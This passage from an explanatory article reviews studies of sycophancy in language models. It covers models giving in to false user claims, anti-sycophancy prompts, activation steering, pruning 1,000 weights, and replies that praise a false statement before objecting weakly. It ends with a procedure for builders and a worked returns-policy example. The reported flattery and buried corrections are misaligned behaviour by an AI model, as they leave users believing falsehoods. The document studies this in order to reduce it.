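These averages limit how well either model could have distinguished correct suggestions from false ones. Let $C$ be the share of correct suggestions that a model adopts and $F$ the share of false ones. If both halves of the test count equally, the adoption rate is $(C+F)/2$. Sonnet's 98% means that $C+F$ was 196%. Neither share can exceed 100%, so Sonnet must have adopted at least 96% of the false suggestions from credible sources. For Opus, $C+F$ was 54%, so it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions, which would have improved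 its answers.

Some of the difference may come from how confident each model was in its first answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore also changed the behaviour of individual models, using two system prompts against sycophancy. The milder one told the model to check the user's claims before agreeing and to point out errors gently. The firmer one told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer just because the user objected.

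Both prompts mentioned only the user, yet models also adopted fewer suggestions from credible sources. The declines for users and credible sources were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones (where 1 is a perfect correlation). The figure for the open models includes a third remedy, activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state to push it away from agreement.

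The prompts had another drawback in small models, as the table shows for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of answers that the model changed under pressure from the user. The last two give its accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA questions when nobody was trying to mislead it.

| Remedy | Unsupported claim or doubt | Claim with a reason | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
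| None | 57.4 | 89.7 | 57.0 | 62.4 |
| Gentle prompt | 21.8 | 79.2 | 35.9 | 37.2 |
| Firm prompt | 43.2 | 89.5 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Activation steering | 55.0 | 85.3 | 45.0 | 21.6 |
| 1,000 weights removed | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 61.6 |

The gentle prompt lowered the model's accuracy by 21 points on MMLU and 25 on TriviaQA, although it seemed to be the best defence against bare assertions. Someone who measured only sycophancy would have chosen it. The prompts also did little once the user gave a reason, even a poor one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gentle prompt made little difference to either kind of claim in the table. It worked much better when the user merely wished for a certain answer, reducing the share of changed answers from 73.6% to 41.8%. But it lowered this model's accuracy on both sets of ordinary questions too.

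#### Removing 1,000 weights

The last row of the table comes from an experiment on why resistance and openness to correction change together. Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights that make a model give in to users, set them to zero, and checked whether the model also stopped accepting corrections from other sources.

They collected 512 cases in which the model had given in. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much less likely those responses would become without it. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on a response, which rises as the response becomes less likely, then removing the weight changes the loss by approximately

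$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

The researchers calculated the size of the same effect on 512 ordinary questions and instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most for them. From the rest of the model's billions of weights, they removed the 1,000 that contributed most to giving in.

The intervention reduced sycophancy and barely affected general ability, as the table shows. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. But the intervention also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources were right. The researchers chose the weights without using any examples of such sources.

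The size of the loss differed between the models. Before the removal, a correct statement from a reliable source raised Llama's log-odds of the right answer by 6.1 when the model was initially wrong. After the removal, it raised them by 2.9, a fall of 53%. The effect of a user's false claim fell by only 35%, so Llama lost more of the useful influence than of the harmful one. Qwen2.5-7B had a better trade-off, with the useful influence falling by 25% and the harmful one by 42%.

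The researchers then repeated the search for weights using only statements from reliable sources. About 39% of the selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. Two searches based on different examples of sycophancy shared 85% and 70% of their selected weights, while a search based on ordinary factual recall shared about 1%.

The overlap is good evidence that the two behaviours share part of their mechanism, although some of it may come from the format, since both sets of examples contained short claims about options in a multiple-choice question. Most of the weights were not shared, so training might be able to reduce one behaviour without reducing the other. Shapira and colleagues call for such training but don't test it.

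### Why a hedged correction may not reach the reader

A model can reject a false claim and still leave the user believing it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to prompts that combine a false statement with a request for something else. For example, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for papers about it. The prompts were in five languages and included no retrieved documents.

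The models objected to the false statement in 65.3% of their replies. They objected more often when a user simply asked whether the statement was true, so they often failed to object to statements they could have recognized as false. They were less likely to object when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend.

Many objections were easy to miss. In 29.4% of replies, the model both objected to the statement and praised or confirmed it, usually with the approval first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies. The replies averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection. A student who wrongly says that Lorentz won the first Nobel Prize in Physics might get a compliment on the topic, a long list of search terms, and one line suggesting that historians usually emphasise Röntgen.

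To see whether readers notice, the researchers recruited 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each participant rated the accuracy of a false statement, read a model's reply to it, picked search terms from the reply, and rated the statement again. The task seemed to be about the quality of the search terms, so participants read the replies much as someone looking for information would.

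Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably lowered belief in the false statements. English speakers rated the statements inaccurate 28.7% of the time after an indirect objection and 46.7% of the time after an explicit correction. For German speakers, the figures were 28.6% and 43.8%. More than half of the ratings were therefore still wrong or undecided after an explicit correction.

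Among the Chinese speakers, however, only replies that first approved of the statement and then objected indirectly changed beliefs significantly. This group also had more formal education than the other two, and the researchers warn that none of the three groups represents all speakers of its language. An explicit correction is the safer choice, at least in English and German.

The researchers also tried a remedy in which they began the model's reply with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. Models then objected more frequently and often more directly. In English, some objected as often as they did when a user asked them to check the statement. However, some models began to object to true statements, so a builder who uses this phrase also has to measure how often that happens.

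### A procedure for builders

None of these remedies alone makes a model reliably distinguish good corrections from bad ones. But a builder can decide in advance which source should prevail, so that the model has to make that judgment less often.

**Decide who is the authority.** The answer depends on the kind of fact, so one rule such as "trust the documents" won't do.

| Kind of fact | Authority | What to do if another source disagrees |
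|---|---|---|
| The user's own circumstances, such as symptoms or preferences | The user | Use the user's account, and ask if a record contradicts it |
| The organisation's rules, such as prices or deadlines | The current page in the database | State the rule and correct the user |
| Settled public facts, such as who won a prize | The best independent evidence | Give the supported answer and name the error |
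| Contested questions | Neither | Describe the positions and who holds them |

One sentence can contain several kinds of claim. A patient who writes "I take 300 mg, which is the normal dose" is the authority on how much they take, but not on whether that dose is normal. The instructions should therefore apply to each claim separately. A Qwen3 model in the 27-model comparison relied more on whichever source its instructions named, which is some evidence that models follow such rules.

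The program should mark each text with its origin and date, taken from the database's own records. It shouldn't repeat a page's description of itself as verified or peer-reviewed. If a user says that a textbook or a tool gave some answer, the program should label this as the user's report until a search confirms it. Otherwise, as Shapira and colleagues found, the report may affect the model's answer almost as much as a real result from the tool.

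**The system should search both with and without the user's premise.** A query that contains a false premise can retrieve pages that share it. The original query is still useful because the user may be right or may have supplied a helpful name. The system should then remove near-identical pages so that copies of one error don't fill the prompt.

When the evidence contradicts a claim, the first sentence of the reply should say plainly which claim is wrong, without praising the question first. If the evidence doesn't settle which of two claims is right, the reply should state both and name their sources. For important facts, the system can send the model a separate request that asks only whether the user's claim is true, since models detect more errors that way.

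Before release, the builder should measure the misleading rate and the correction rate separately for users and documents. The test should include cases in which the user is right and cases in which the database is right. The builder should also measure accuracy without any misleading text, because the gentle prompt greatly reduced it in Llama.

#### A worked case

Suppose an online shop accepts returns for 30 days and repairs or replaces faulty goods for a year. An old page, which the shop replaced in March but never deleted, lists a 60-day return period. A customer writes: "I have 60 days to return things. My headphones arrived 45 days ago and the left side has stopped working. How do I get a refund?"

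The system relies on the customer for the fault and on the shop's current page for the return period. It can confirm the delivery date in the shop's records. A search in the customer's words finds the old page, because both mention 60 days, while a neutral search for the return period and the rules on faulty headphones finds the current pages. The prompt includes each page's date, so the model can identify which one is out of date.

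A good reply would be: "The return period is 30 days, not 60, so it has ended. Because the left side has stopped working, you can have the headphones repaired or replaced free of charge." It corrects the customer's mistake about the return period and uses the fault that only the customer knew about. A model that treated everything in the message as unreliable might have refused the return and never mentioned the guarantee.

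Suppose the customer pastes an email from the shop promising members 60 days for returns. The email could be genuine, and the database could be missing a rule. The system should search for the membership terms and check whether the customer is a member. If both support the email, the system should state that its earlier answer was wrong and offer the refund. If the search finds nothing, it should point out that the email and the returns page disagree, and pass the case to staff.

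Before release, the shop compares a plain prompt with a cautious one that tells the model to doubt claims that contradict its first answer. In this invented test, the model initially gets 80% of questions right, and each prompt's misleading and correction rates are the same for customers' claims as for documents. Half of the customers' claims about policy are true, and 95% of the shop's pages are true. The earlier formula for the change in accuracy gives these results.

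| Prompt | Misleading rate | Correction rate | Change from customers' claims | Change from the shop's pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 90% | −3.0 points | +15.9 points |
| Cautious | 10% | 50% | +1.0 point | +9.1 points |

The cautious prompt is better when fewer than two thirds of the added texts are true, and the plain one is better when more are. The shop therefore needs a prompt that makes the model rely less on customers' claims about policy but not less on the shop's own pages. It has to test that prompt separately, because prompts that mentioned only the user also made models less likely to follow credible sources.
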